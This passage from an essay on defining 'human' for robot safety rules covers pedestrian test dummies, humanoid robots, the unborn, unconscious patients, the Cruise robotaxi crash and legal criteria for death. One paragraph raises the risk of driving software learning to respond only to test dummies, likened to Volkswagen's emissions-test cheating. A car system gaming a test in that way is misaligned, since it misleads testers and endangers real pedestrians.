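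The movement test can be more detailed when a car uses radar. A moving object shifts the frequency of the radar signal by 2v/λ, where v is its speed towards the radar and λ is the wavelength. At the 77 gigahertz that many car radars use, λ is about 3.9 millimetres, so a person approaching at 5 km/h shifts the signal by about 710 hertz. A foot swinging forward at 4 metres per second shifts it by about 2,050 hertz, while the foot on the ground doesn't shift it at all. This pattern of shifts, called the micro-Doppler effect, distinguishes a walker from a mannequin on a trolley. But Humanetics (2025) sells adult and child dummies whose moving legs reproduce it.

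Combining the tests helps only if the engineer chooses the right combination. Suppose that each test wrongly rejects 1 per cent of people, and that the errors are independent. If the robot treats a figure as human only when it passes all five, it misses:

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9 per cent of people

If the robot treats a figure as human unless it fails all five tests, it misses only 0.01⁵, or one person in ten billion. That estimate is far too optimistic because the errors aren't independent. Snow over a buried skier hides her shape, warmth and breathing, and keeps her from moving. This second policy is still much better than the first for a protective rule. It also leaves most of the false alarms in place, since a mannequin has depth. The nurse on the hospital poster is flat, cold and still, and doesn't breathe, but she is in a corridor, where people normally go, so the robot would keep waiting for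 her. It would be simpler for the staff to record that the figure at that spot is a poster.

### Cars must brake for a dummy

Laboratories test emergency braking on dummies to avoid endangering real pedestrians. A car that brakes only for humans will hit the dummy and fail the test if it correctly recognises that the dummy is not human.

The sensing premise requires the car to detect every human. It doesn't require the car to detect nothing else as human, which is a separate condition, exactness:

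∀x (Detected(x) → Human(x))

A car that passes the test by detecting the dummy as human violates exactness, but it may still satisfy the sensing premise, the premise that the protective rule needs. An engineer who has chosen a broad outer bound therefore has no conflict with the test. She could even include the dummy in her specification by requiring the car to brake for anything that is or resembles a human. A car could also pass by braking for the dummy as an ordinary obstacle, provided its software doesn't ignore objects soft enough to hit.

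In the main braking tests of Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), cars approach an adult dummy at 10 to 60 km/h. The dummy crosses at a walking speed of 5 km/h or a running speed of 8 km/h, by day and by night, and a child dummy comes out from behind parked cars.

Both dummies must meet an international standard from ISO (2018), which ISO confirmed as current in 2024. It describes a dummy's body as a "physical structure that resembles a human used to activate sensor systems". The adult dummy represents a man of average size walking, and the child dummy represents a six- or seven-year-old running. The standard specifies no sexual characteristics for either, because a car's detection shouldn't depend on them. Moving legs must follow the phases of a human step, but arm movements are optional, since real pedestrians don't always swing their arms. The standard also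 covers how the clothed dummy looks to a camera, how it reflects radar, and how warm it appears in infrared.

In other ways the dummy must differ from a person. A car that hits it at 60 km/h should suffer no more than cosmetic damage, and the testers should be able to put the dummy back together with hand tools.

Newer dummies cover a wider range of ages. AB Dynamics' *Soft Pedestrian 360 Child approved by Euro NCAP* announces a child dummy with an age-appropriate gait and tuned radar and lidar reflections. ISO (2025) has specified two stationary targets representing younger children, an infant of 9 to 12 months and a two-year-old. These targets matter for the engineer's outer bound because a car can pass every test with the older child dummy and still fail to detect a toddler sitting on a driveway.

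The dummies' designers judged them partly by how well cars responded to them. *Evaluation of pedestrian targets for use in AEB testing* describes an event where the available dummies were tested with 16 vehicles that had different sensors (AEB is automatic emergency braking). The vehicles were best at detecting the dummies that met the experts' initial specifications. That supports the specifications, but the test could have missed a feature of real people that none of those vehicles used.

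Euro NCAP's track tests give carmakers little reason to distinguish people from likenesses. The view around the test area must not contain silhouettes shaped like the dummy that plays the pedestrian. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) lists clutter that laboratories can add, such as bins, bollards, parked bicycles and street lights, but no posters, statues or shop mannequins. In two of the arrangements, another dummy stands near the pedestrian's path as a bystander.

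A more serious danger, as with the breathing dummies, is software that responds only to the dummy. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A carmaker could create a similar problem unintentionally, because a system trained on many hours of track tests could come to rely on some quirk of the dummies. The best check is evidence from real streets. Euro NCAP already requires carmakers to show from real-world driving that their systems can detect and classify objects in certain conditions that affect perception.

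### Dummies for robots that touch people

A robot that works beside people may touch them, so its testers need to know what the contact does to a body. *Some ideas to evaluate safety of robot – human collision*, an undated set of slides on the website of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes measuring this with a dummy. The slides are one engineer's personal proposal, not a standard. The dummy would have the right body measurements, flesh of the right softness and built-in sensors, and the engineer would compare the sensor readings with injury criteria.

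He modelled the contact mathematically and compared the model with an experiment in which a 1.9-kilogram wooden block struck a lower leg at about 2 metres per second. The peak force was 430 newtons in the experiment and 398 in the model, and the compression was 25 millimetres in both. The simple model came close here, but one experiment on one part of the body can't establish much about a head or a hand.

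This dummy would imitate a person differently from Euro NCAP's. The Euro NCAP dummy has to register as a pedestrian on a car's sensors, but its body is built to come apart harmlessly. The robot dummy has to respond to pressure as flesh does, which it could do without a face or clothes. A definition based on appearance might therefore miss it. One based on softness might include it, but might also include objects such as sofa cushions.

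Suppose the workshop arm uses a camera to decide how hard it may press. If the camera classifies the faceless dummy as an object, the arm presses with 400 newtons and fails the test, although it might have treated Ana correctly. If the camera classifies the dummy as human and the arm keeps its distance, the testers never measure the contact. They would have to test the camera with people at a safe distance and, separately, test the force limit with the dummy in the arm's way.

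### Robots that look like people

Humanoid robots, unlike mannequins, walk and gesture. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) reports that more than 120 companies are developing over 160 models. The models average 163 centimetres in height and 66 kilograms in weight, about the size of a person. Some roll on wheels, but a standing model with legs meets Salay and Czarnecki's necessary and sufficient conditions for a pedestrian.

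Once humanoid robots are common, movement is no longer good evidence that something is a person. A humanoid also has depth, its motors give off heat, and it works in places designed for people. It doesn't breathe, but a test for breathing would miss a person holding her breath. Touch would usually identify a humanoid, because nearly all models have a shell of metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic, though a metal hand might well trigger a table saw designed to stop for fingers.

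Robots that treat humanoid robots as human can obstruct each other. If two humanoids each have a rule to stop while a human is within 2 metres, and they meet in a corridor, both will stop and stay there until somebody moves one of them. They could also never get near enough to each other to lift a table together.

The mistake becomes dangerous when a robot has to choose between a person and something that looks like one. Prather and Keller suggest that a standard might require a humanoid to show that it can fall away from anyone nearby, since a machine weighing more than 60 kilograms could trap a toddler underneath. If a robot loses its balance with Ana on its left and another humanoid on its right, it should fall to the right, but it has no reason to if the outer bound includes both. Prather and Keller also note that existing requirements for robots that work beside people are far from setting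 a target success rate for identifying nearby humans.

The engineer can exempt the humanoids in her workshop, as she did the crates. The exemption shouldn't depend on appearance, because a person in a robot costume or an exoskeleton could qualify. Each robot could broadcast its position in a coded radio signal, so that the others exempt only the machines on the workshop's list. But if a technician removed a faulty robot's transmitter and put it in her pocket, the robots could exempt her too. The transmitter should stop working as soon as anyone takes it out of the robot, and the exemption should lapse whenever a person might be within reach of the exempted machine.

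## Unborn children

For most robot tasks, the engineer doesn't need to know whether an unborn child is a human being. If the workshop arm never strikes a pregnant woman, it never strikes the embryo or fetus inside her. (An embryo is called a fetus from eight weeks after fertilisation.) The dispute about the unborn is partly moral and religious, and engineers can't settle it, so they should first find out which machines it affects.

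### When the answer changes what a robot may do

Suppose that a robot can't harm a fetus without also harming the woman who carries it:

∀w ∀f ((Carries(w, f) ∧ Harms(robot, f)) → Harms(robot, w))

If this premise is true, a rule that protects every woman also protects every fetus in the womb, even if Human(f) is false. Whether Human(f) is true therefore matters only in cases where the premise is false.

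A drug, exposure or injury that a pregnant woman tolerates can still harm the fetus. In the late 1950s doctors began to prescribe thalidomide, a sedative that seemed very safe for adults, and it caused severe malformations in thousands of babies. A hospital robot that delivers such a drug could harm fetuses without harming the patients who take it. Radiation and some industrial chemicals also affect a fetus more than an adult. A blow to the abdomen can detach the placenta from the wall of the uterus, which can kill the fetus even if the woman has only minor injuries.

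With medical robots, the woman's interests and the fetus's can conflict. An embryo sometimes implants in a fallopian tube, where it has almost no chance of surviving and can rupture the tube and kill the woman. A surgical robot that removes the embryo ends its life, so if the embryo counts as human, the protective rule forbids the operation. The rule covers only harm that the robot causes, so a robot that let the woman bleed to death would still have a valid proof of safety.

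Whether embryos count as human beings matters most for a robot in a fertility clinic. The embryos it handles are in dishes and freezers, so protecting a pregnant woman would not also protect them.

### Four proposed starting points

The earliest commonly proposed starting point for a human being is fertilisation. In *The Ontological Status of Embryos*, Lee, Tollefsen and George (2014) argue that the union of sperm and egg produces a new member of the human species, which normally remains the same individual from then on. In *The First Fourteen Days of Human Life*, Lee and George (2006) point to the embryo's complex, coordinated development between days 1 and 6, before it has finished implanting.

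The main objection to counting a fertilised cell as a human being is that an early embryo can become two people. If twins come from one embryo, it can't have been the same individual as both of them, since they are different people. Smith and Brogaard (2003), in *Sixteen Days*, also describe rare cases in which two fertilised cells fuse and develop into one ordinary person. Counting each cell as a human being would mean that two human beings became one.

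Those cases suggest a later starting point, about two weeks after fertilisation, when twinning is no longer possible. The philosopher Norman Ford argued for roughly this view. As The Philosophers' Magazine explains his argument, the first few cells are like marbles in a bag, held together by a membrane but not yet working together as an organism. Opponents reply that something can be one individual even if it could have split.

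A third proposal is viability, the point when the fetus could survive outside the womb and so no longer needs one particular woman's body. But viability depends on the nearest hospital as well as on the fetus. If a woman 23 weeks pregnant travelled from a city with a neonatal unit to a remote island, her fetus would stop being viable on the way, and a robot travelling with her would have to stop counting it as a human being, although nothing in her body had changed. Smith and Brogaard make the same objection about advances in technology.

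Birth is much easier to observe, and it is when the child first lives apart from the mother's body. But a baby hardly changes in the minute before birth, and Smith and Brogaard compare being born to an astronaut leaving her spaceship.

### "Sixteen Days" and its twelve conditions

Smith and Brogaard try to derive the starting point instead of choosing one. They write down what it takes to be a single organism and check when a developing human first meets the conditions. There are twelve:

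- Conditions 1 to 6 define a substance, in Aristotle's sense. It can change and stay the same thing, can't become a different substance and go on existing, and takes up space. It also has a complete outer boundary of its own, has no gaps between its parts, and doesn't need something else to carry it, as a smile needs a face.
- Conditions 7 to 10 separate living organisms from things like footballs. An organism has a covering over nearly all its surface, its temperature and chemistry must stay within certain limits, the covering shields it from outside disturbances, and it has its own mechanisms for restoring those limits and repairing the covering.
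- Condition 11 is that it can't divide by itself into two or more things that meet the first ten.
- Condition 12 is that it isn't merely a part of a larger organism.

Condition 12 is needed to exclude a man's heart, which meets the other eleven. It requires that if x is part of a larger thing that meets conditions 1 to 11, that thing also contain a niche for x, which is a surrounding space that x fits into and can leave. A man in a spaceship passes because the ship is his niche, but his heart fails because it is attached to the rest of him.

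Anything that meets all twelve and results from normal human reproduction is, on this account, a human being. Smith and Brogaard then go through 14 candidate starting points, including these:

| Stage | Days after fertilisation | Smith and Brogaard's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Single cell | 0 | an organism, but it ceases to exist when it divides |
| Cluster of cells | 0–3 | many things, because the cells don't communicate |
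| Early blastocyst (a hollow ball of cells) | 4 | can't yet restore its own stability as a whole |
| Implantation | 6–13 | still can't |
| Gastrulation | 14–16 | a human being begins to exist |
| First brain stem | 40–43 | a change in only one part |
| Viability | about 130 | depends on technology |
| Birth | 266 | a move from one environment to another |

During gastrulation, the embryo's cells move and fold into three layers. These will form the skin and nerves, the muscles and skeleton, and the lining of the gut. The embryo gains a head end, a front and a back. It can no longer split into twins, because neither half could repeat the folding.

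Smith and Brogaard claim only that their conditions are sufficient, which would establish that a human being exists by day 16. To show that none exists earlier, they need the conditions to be necessary too, and they treat them that way when they reject earlier stages for failing one or more. The engineer shouldn't treat them as necessary in her rule. Conjoined twins share part of their surface, so neither has the complete boundary that condition 4 requires. Smith and Brogaard still count them as two human beings, but if her rule made condition 4 necessary, a proof checker could derive that neither twin is human.

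### Different answers from the same conditions

Damschen, Gómez-Lobo and Schönecker (2006), in *Sixteen Days?*, accept the framework for the sake of argument and conclude that nearly all human beings begin at fertilisation. They point out that the membrane around the first cell stays whole when the cell divides and surrounds all the new cells, so the embryo keeps one outer boundary. They also cite research on mice which suggested that the point where the sperm enters affects which cells later form the embryo and which the placenta. If so, the cells must exchange information. Other embryologists have since disputed the mouse results. They add that doctors can remove a cell for genetic testing without apparent harm, which suggests that the embryo can restore its own stability.

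They object that condition 11 assumes its conclusion. Adults can't split into twins, but whether an individual that can split is a human being is the point in dispute. A stick that someone could break in two is still one stick. The rate of natural identical twinning is also at most 0.25 per cent, so most embryos never undergo the split that supposedly stops them from being one individual.

Smith and Brogaard had partly conceded this. They allow that a human being might exist before gastrulation if human beings, like amoebas, can have the potential to divide. In a note about the mouse research, they add "or perhaps earlier" to their date.

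Kingma (2018), in *Nine Months*, applies the conditions and gets birth. Smith and Brogaard had argued that the fetus lies in a cavity inside the woman much as a tub of yogurt sits in a refrigerator, with no tube joining the two. But the umbilical cord is such a tube. Kingma considers three ways to draw the outer boundary of the fetus:

- If the fetus ends at the navel or a little way along the cord, the boundary cuts through continuous tissue and flowing blood.
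- If it includes the placenta, the boundary has to run through a region where the woman's cells and the fetus's intermingle, with no membrane between them.
- If it includes everything inside the outer membrane, the boundary still has to cross that region.

Whichever she chooses, the fetus has no complete boundary until birth, so it fails condition 4 and is part of the woman. On this view a barely viable premature baby is a human organism and an overdue 4-kilogram fetus is not. Kingma replies that this seems odd only to someone who secretly defines a human organism by something like its psychological capabilities. She doesn't endorse the conditions. Dropping the emphasis on boundaries would avoid the result, as would allowing one organism to be part of another, an option Kingma also explores in *Lady Parts*.

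The conditions are far more careful than a list of arms and legs, but like that list, they contain terms that still need interpretation, such as "boundary" and "mechanism". The date they give depends on whether a membrane inherited from the egg counts as a boundary and whether a placenta interrupts one. The dispute also affects how the engineer builds her world model. If the model treats a fetus as part of the woman, it may list only one object for the two of them, and a rule about "every x" will then never apply to the fetus separately. The engineer can list the fetus as its own object without taking a side on whether it is part of the woman.

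Smith and Brogaard, like Kingma, stress that no moral conclusion follows directly from their answers. Killing a human being is sometimes justified, for instance in self-defence. The protective rule makes no such exceptions, so the answer alone would determine what a robot following it may do.

### Legal definitions read as code

Legislators can stipulate who counts as a human being for a particular purpose, so their definitions look easier to copy. The U.S. Congress, in its *Born-Alive Infants Protection Act of 2002*, fixed part of the meaning of "person", "human being", "child" and "individual" throughout federal law. The provision, 1 U.S.C. § 8, translates fairly directly into logic:

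BornAlive(x) ≡ Out(x) ∧ (Breathes(x) ∨ Heartbeat(x) ∨ CordPulse(x) ∨ Moves(x))

∀x ((HomoSapiens(x) ∧ BornAlive(x)) → Human(x))

Out(x) means that x has completely left the mother's body, whether or not the umbilical cord is cut. After that, a single sign of life is enough at any stage of development: breathing, a beating heart, a pulse in the cord or a definite movement of voluntary muscles.

Congress wrote that the term "human being" "shall include" infants born alive, so being born alive is sufficient to count as a human being under the statute. The statute doesn't decide whether a fetus also counts, because a separate clause neither affirms nor denies any legal status before birth.

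It also leaves unclear how a robot should treat newborns who show no sign of life until doctors revive them. A court can decide afterward whether the baby took a breath, but a robot assisting at the birth has to act before anyone knows whether it will. The engineer should therefore have the robot treat every baby that has left the womb as human until a doctor declares otherwise.

Another federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1841, makes it a separate offence to kill or injure an unborn child while committing certain federal crimes. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection of unborn children* chapter, the definition is:

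UnbornChild(x) ≡ HomoSapiens(x) ∧ InWomb(x)

The definition applies at any stage of development, so an embryo counts as soon as it is in the womb. It excludes an embryo in a freezer and, read literally, one in a fallopian tube. Smith and Brogaard observe that for most of pregnancy the fetus isn't strictly inside the uterine cavity, because it lies in a separate cavity within the uterine lining. No judge would accept that as a defence, but if the engineer defined InWomb(x) as "x is in the uterine cavity", a proof checker would exclude nearly every fetus.

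Two features of § 1841 are useful for writing a robot's safety rule. First, an offender need not have known that the woman was pregnant, so the definition of an unborn child doesn't depend on detecting the pregnancy. Second, the exceptions are separate from the definition. The section doesn't permit prosecution of the woman herself, or of anyone else for an abortion with her consent or for medical treatment of her or her unborn child. In all of these cases the fetus still meets the definition, and the exception depends on who acted and why.

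On 16 February 2024, in *LePage v. The Center for Reproductive Medicine, P.C.*, seven of the nine justices of the Supreme Court of Alabama held that the state's wrongful-death law covers frozen embryos outside the womb. The judgment, quoted in NTD's *In Vitro Embryos Are Children Protected Under Law*, applies to unborn children "without exception based on developmental stage, physical location, or any other ancillary characteristics". The case began in December 2020, when a hospital patient wandered into a fertility clinic's storage room and removed frozen embryos, according to Health Law Weekly's *Alabama Supreme Court Holds Frozen Embryos Are Children Under Wrongful Death Statute* (2024). The embryos were destroyed, and the affected couples sued the clinic.

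Within three weeks the state had a new statute, the Alabama Code's *Civil and criminal immunity regarding in vitro fertilization* (2024). It protects people and organisations from lawsuits and prosecution over the death of an embryo "when providing or receiving services related to in vitro fertilization", but doesn't redefine "child". According to BillTrack50's summary, equipment makers can still be sued, but only for the price of the affected treatment cycle. As worded, the statute protects an embryologist who drops an embryo, but apparently not a stranger who walks in and drops one.

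European judges have been more reluctant to give a general answer. In 1991 a doctor in Lyon confused two patients named Vo, one about five months pregnant and there for a check-up, the other due to have a contraceptive coil removed. He tried to remove a coil from the pregnant woman and pierced the amniotic sac, and she lost the pregnancy. France's highest criminal court held that the law on unintentional homicide didn't cover the fetus. In *Vo v. France* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of the right to life. The judges declined to decide in the abstract whether an unborn child is a person, and left it largely to each country to decide when the right to life begins.

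The table imagines one embryo under these laws as its circumstances change.

| Situation | Law | Is it covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen in Alabama; a stranger destroys it | Alabama wrongful death | yes, as a child |
| Frozen in Alabama; clinic staff destroy it during treatment | Alabama wrongful death and the 2024 immunity | still a child, but nobody can sue |
| Frozen in Alabama | 18 U.S.C. § 1841 | no |
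| In the womb; someone injures it while committing a listed federal crime | 18 U.S.C. § 1841 | yes |
| In the womb at 20 weeks; a careless doctor in France kills it | French unintentional homicide | no |
| Born in the US and breathing | 1 U.S.C. § 8 | yes |

To copy these laws, the engineer would need a predicate that also depended on the place, the purpose and the person acting. A robot carrying frozen embryos to another state might have to reclassify them at the border.

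### A safety limit that depends on a declaration

US radiation regulators set a precise limit to protect the unborn without settling whether they are human beings. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule 10 CFR 20.1208 requires employers to keep the dose an embryo or fetus receives from its mother's work at or below 5 millisieverts over the whole pregnancy. The usual limit for an adult worker is 50 millisieverts a year, or 37.5 when prorated over nine months.

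The employer calculates the fetus's dose by adding the woman's dose from penetrating external radiation and the fetus's dose from any radioactive material inside either of them. The employer must also try to avoid large peaks above a steady monthly rate, which for the full 5 millisieverts would be about 0.56 millisieverts a month.

The limit applies only if the woman has declared her pregnancy to her employer in writing, with an estimated date of conception. She doesn't have to declare it, even if she is visibly pregnant, and she can withdraw the declaration at any time. If the fetus has already received more than 5 millisieverts when she declares, or is within 0.5 of that limit, the employer complies if the fetus receives no more than another 0.5 millisieverts during the rest of the pregnancy. A fetus that had received 4.8 millisieverts could therefore receive a total of 5.3.

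The limit can't help in the weeks before a woman knows she is pregnant, but an automatic limit could remove her from her usual work and force her to disclose something private. In a 1991 case about lead exposure at the battery maker Johnson Controls, the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer couldn't bar fertile women from jobs to protect fetuses they might conceive, and it left decisions about future children to the parents.

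For members of the public, the commission's limit is only 1 millisievert a year. At that level a pregnant visitor doesn't need a separate rule, so nobody has to ask her. A robot designer can do the same wherever a limit low enough for a fetus still lets the robot work. (In May 2025 a presidential order told the commission to reconsider its radiation limits, so the figures may change.)

### Force limits for robots and pregnant women

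The force and pressure limits for robots that may touch people don't include a similar allowance for pregnancy. They come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification whose contents ISO moved into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218. For the pressure limits, researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. The limits for steady contact with the abdomen are 110 newtons of force and 140 newtons per square centimetre of pressure, with no separate figure for pregnant women.

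Recruiting pregnant volunteers wouldn't have filled the gap, because the method measures when pressure hurts the volunteer. It can't measure when the placenta starts to separate or the fetus is injured. The engineer therefore can't cite these limits as evidence that 110 newtons on a pregnant woman's abdomen, or even the workshop's own limit of 100 newtons, is safe for the fetus.

The simplest remedy is to forbid the arm from touching anyone's abdomen. It would then have to stop earlier whenever someone stood at the bench, because the bench is at waist height, but it wouldn't need to detect pregnancy.

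### Three ways to write the rule

The engineer's first option is to include the unborn in the human predicate from some starting point. If she chooses fertilisation, the sensing premise is very hard to satisfy, since home pregnancy tests detect a hormone that appears only after the embryo begins to implant. The robot would have to assume that everyone who might be pregnant is pregnant, much as it assumes that a closed car is occupied. Including the unborn also rules out the operation on the fallopian tube and most of a fertility clinic's work, unless she adds exceptions like those in § 1841. She would also have to decide whether the exception for the woman herself extends to a robot acting on her instructions, since otherwise a household robot might refuse to bring a pregnant woman a glass of wine.

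Her second option is to exclude the unborn, so that the predicate becomes true at birth. The surgical and laboratory robots can then do their work. But she has to say which moment the predicate refers to. Suppose a robot delivers thalidomide to a woman in early pregnancy, and the child is born seven months later with malformed arms. The woman was the only human being involved when the robot acted, but the child is human by the time he lives with the injury the robot caused.

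If the rule considers only who is human at the time of the action, the robot may deliver the drug. If the rule also covers anyone who later becomes human, the robot may not deliver it, but the rule still allows the robot to kill the fetus, because then nobody is born. A designer who excludes the unborn has to accept one of these results or add a rule about exposure during pregnancy.

The third option is a separate predicate, Unborn(x), with its own rules. These could include a radiation limit, a list of drugs that need a doctor's approval and a ban on touching the abdomen. The engineer could leave Human(x) undecided for embryos, because each rule would specify what the robot may do. She would still need a starting point for Unborn(x), but it could differ between rules. A drug rule might apply from fertilisation, while a rule about pressure on the abdomen might start some weeks later.

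A separate predicate doesn't make the choice neutral. People who believe an embryo is a human being will object that it gets weaker protection than a newborn, while those who disagree may object to every restriction the rules place on a pregnant woman. The engineer also has to specify what settles a conflict between the woman's interests and the fetus's, such as the woman's decision, her doctor's or local law. A factory arm may never need that clause because it can easily keep away from everyone's abdomen, but a surgical robot can't operate on a pregnant woman without it.

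## People who are unconscious, and the dead

People who are asleep, have fainted or are under anaesthetic are clearly human beings, but a definition can exclude them by requiring awareness or behaviour such as moving or speaking. The engineer can fix such a definition, but she then has to decide whether to count people who will never wake up, and whether to count the dead.

### A definition for every posture

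The workshop definition excluded Ben because he was lying still. A definition that required speech or an answer to a question would also exclude him, along with every baby.

Bodily criteria that hold in any posture would fix this. For example, HumanBody(x) could mean that x descends from members of the species *Homo sapiens* and has a head joined to a torso. This is true of Ben whether he is standing, curled up or unconscious. It excludes mannequins and humanoid robots, which have no ancestors, and early embryos, which a separate rule would cover. A robot can't see ancestry, but that is a sensing problem rather than a flaw in the definition.

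A corpse is the hard case for this definition because it keeps its ancestry, head and torso. A man who has just died in his sleep has the same shape as one who is still sleeping. If the engineer wants to treat them differently, she needs to add a condition about being alive.

### Awareness, and the capacity for it

A definition that requires present awareness implies this, where t is a time:

∀x ∀t (Human(x, t) → Aware(x, t))

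If the definition of a human being requires consciousness, a patient under general anaesthetic from nine until noon is not human for those three hours, and a robot in the operating theatre could crush her without breaking the protective rule.

The usual fix is to require the capacity for awareness rather than awareness itself. A sleeping pianist can still play the piano in the sense that she has the skill and could use it if she woke up. Similarly, the patient's brain could produce awareness if the drug wore off.

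The engineer has to define what "could" means. If it covers only what the brain can do in its present state, a drugged patient still fails the test. If it covers anything that some future treatment might achieve, almost anyone with a brain might pass. A sensible definition lies in between, perhaps that the person would regain awareness if sleep, the effect of a drug or a treatable illness ended.

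A patient in a permanent vegetative state lacks even the capacity for awareness in the sense just described. She breathes without a machine, and her eyes open and close in a daily cycle, but she shows no sign of awareness.

The philosopher Robert Veatch accepted what follows from this. Clinton (2025), in *Defining Death Anew*, a history of the American debate, explains that in the 1970s he took consciousness to be what is essentially significant about human beings. Someone who had permanently lost it had therefore died, even if the body was still alive. His critics replied in different ways:

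- Richard Roelofs pointed out that a frog survives the loss of part of its brain, and saw no reason to treat the human case differently.
- Elizabeth Linehan argued that Veatch had confused the ability to interact with the capacity for consciousness, and that nobody could be sure consciousness was absent while any of the brain still worked. She thought it worse to treat a living human as a corpse than to treat a corpse as a living human.
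- Douglas Walton found the position coherent, but thought doctors knew much less about whether this kind of loss was irreversible than about the loss of the whole brain's functions.

Linehan's point about interaction has since gained experimental support. In 2024, Bodien and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 241 patients with brain injuries who showed no visible response to commands. When asked to imagine doing something, such as playing tennis, 60 of them showed brain activity indicating that they were following the instruction. A definition based on visible responses would have excluded all 241, though one based on awareness would have to include at least those 60.

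The engineer can avoid this argument in the protective rule by leaving awareness out of the definition of a human. A robot has no need to harm patients in a vegetative state, so protecting every living human body barely restricts what it can do. The rule that the robot obeys only humans needs a narrow definition, so requiring present awareness is useful there. For example, the robot should ignore a sleeping man who mumbles "turn on the gas".

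### A woman underneath a car

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi ran over a woman in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath it. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise (2024) published an investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical annex by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timings scattered through these documents into one sequence.

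She was walking against the signal and had crossed the taxi's lane when oncoming traffic made her pause in the next one. A Nissan with a human driver hit her there and threw her back into the taxi's path. The table gives times from the moment the taxi hit her.

| Seconds | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | the Nissan hits her at about 35 km/h |
| −0.78 | she lands face down in the taxi's lane |
| −0.3 | the software correctly classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
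| −0.25 | the taxi begins to brake and steer because something occupies the space ahead |
| 0 | the taxi hits her at about 30 km/h |
| 0.23 | its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | it stops |
| 1.83 | it moves off again |
| 8.8 | it stops for good |

In the last seven seconds it dragged her about 6 metres (20 feet), at up to 12 km/h.

According to the annex, when the software decided how to respond to a collision, it treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a vulnerable road user, whether or not it had identified the object. That category is close to an outer bound, and it included her. Exponent concluded that the lapses in classifying her did not contribute to what the taxi did after hitting her. Her case therefore differs from that of Ben, whom the workshop definition stopped counting as human.

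Just before the impact, the taxi's own body hid most of her from the lidar sensors, leaving only a raised leg in view. As a result, the software misjudged her position and classified the collision as a side impact. The taxi was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but to pull over into the outermost lane after a side impact. It was already in that lane, but an error in its map kept the software from detecting this, so the taxi drove on to look for a better place to stop.

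Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. The taxi finally stopped because her body resisted its movement, making one wheel turn differently from the others, which the taxi registered as a fault. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

Even a perfect definition of "human" would not have prevented this, because the robot must also keep track of the humans it has found. If Known(x, t) means that the robot's world model contains x at step t, the engineer could require:

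∀x ∀t ((Known(x, t) ∧ ¬AccountedFor(x, t)) → Known(x, t + 1))

The rule keeps a person in the robot's model until the robot has evidence of where she went. When she disappears from view, the robot must treat every place she could have reached as occupied, including the space under its own wheels. The taxi had tracked this woman for more than half a minute and recorded another car hitting her. Koopman argues that it should at least have needed approval from the remote staff before it moved again. The staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the taxi was already pulling over.

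Koopman is also harsher than Exponent about the impact itself. Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided the woman entirely by starting to brake when she landed in its lane, but judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman replies that the industry advertises faster reactions than a human's, and that the taxi reacted slowly for a computer.

Cruise recalled the software, which was running on 950 driverless vehicles. According to NHTSA, the company said the fault could occur after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground", and that the taxi would have stayed where it was if it had been running the new version.

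People lying on the ground are harder to detect than people standing, even when there has been no collision. If a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart vertically, they are about 10 centimetres apart at 30 metres, so around 17 of them hit a standing adult who is 1.75 metres tall. If she lies across the road with her body 25 centimetres high, only two or three hit her. Software that discards objects with very few points, to avoid braking for litter, might discard her too. The dummies in Euro NCAP's main pedestrian braking tests walk or run, so a good score is no evidence that a car would detect someone lying down.

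### Two legal criteria for death

Human(x) now includes every living human body, whatever its posture and whether or not it is aware, so the engineer needs to know when a body stops living. The most influential legal answer in the United States is the Uniform Determination of Death Act of 1980, a model law that Clinton counts as in force in 37 states. Under the Act, an individual is dead who has sustained either of these:

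- "irreversible cessation of circulatory and respiratory functions"
- "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem"

Until the middle of the twentieth century, one criterion for death would have been enough, because a person whose heart stops soon loses all brain function, and a person whose brain stops working stops breathing. Once mechanical ventilators came into use, a patient's heart could keep beating for days after the brain had permanently stopped working.

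In 1968 a committee at Harvard proposed treating such patients as dead. Clinton shows that its reasons were largely practical, including the burden of care on families and hospitals. The new criterion also helped transplant surgeons, who could remove organs while blood still flowed through them. The Act's drafters wanted every state to have the same law, so they chose not to say why the two criteria should both count as death.

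James Bernat, a neurologist, objected to this at the time. He and two colleagues proposed a statute that defined all death as the death of the brain and treated a stopped heart only as evidence of it. They wrote that a standard of death had to be adequate in every case, "not merely the overwhelming number". A designer who wants to prove something about every x also needs a standard that is adequate in every case.

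The Act leaves the tests for death to doctors. Alexander Capron and Leon Kass, whose 1972 model law influenced the Act, had distinguished four levels: the basic concept of death, general physiological standards, operational criteria, and specific tests. The Act sets general standards, so someone who copied it into a specification would still have to supply the tests.

For brain death, the testing starts by ruling out conditions that can imitate it. The checklist in *Variability in Diagnosing Brain Death at an Academic Medical Center* requires that the patient have no sedatives in the body, no severe chemical imbalance, adequate blood pressure and a temperature of at least 36 °C. The doctor then looks for any response to pain and for reflexes that depend on the brain stem:

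- the pupils shrink in bright light;
- the eyelids close when something touches the cornea;
- the patient coughs or gags when something touches the throat or airway;
- the eyes move when the doctor turns the head or runs cold water into an ear.

If all of these are absent, the doctor performs an apnea test. The doctor takes the patient off the ventilator, continues to supply oxygen, and watches whether the rising level of carbon dioxide triggers an attempt to breathe. *Brain death* (Spears, Mian and Greer, 2022) also discusses ancillary tests that can supplement the bedside examination. Variations in practice between hospitals are widely reported, according to *Determination of Brain Death/Death by Neurologic Criteria in Adults* (Cormier, Marinelli and colleagues, 2026), a guide for teaching the examination.

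### "Irreversible" and "all functions"

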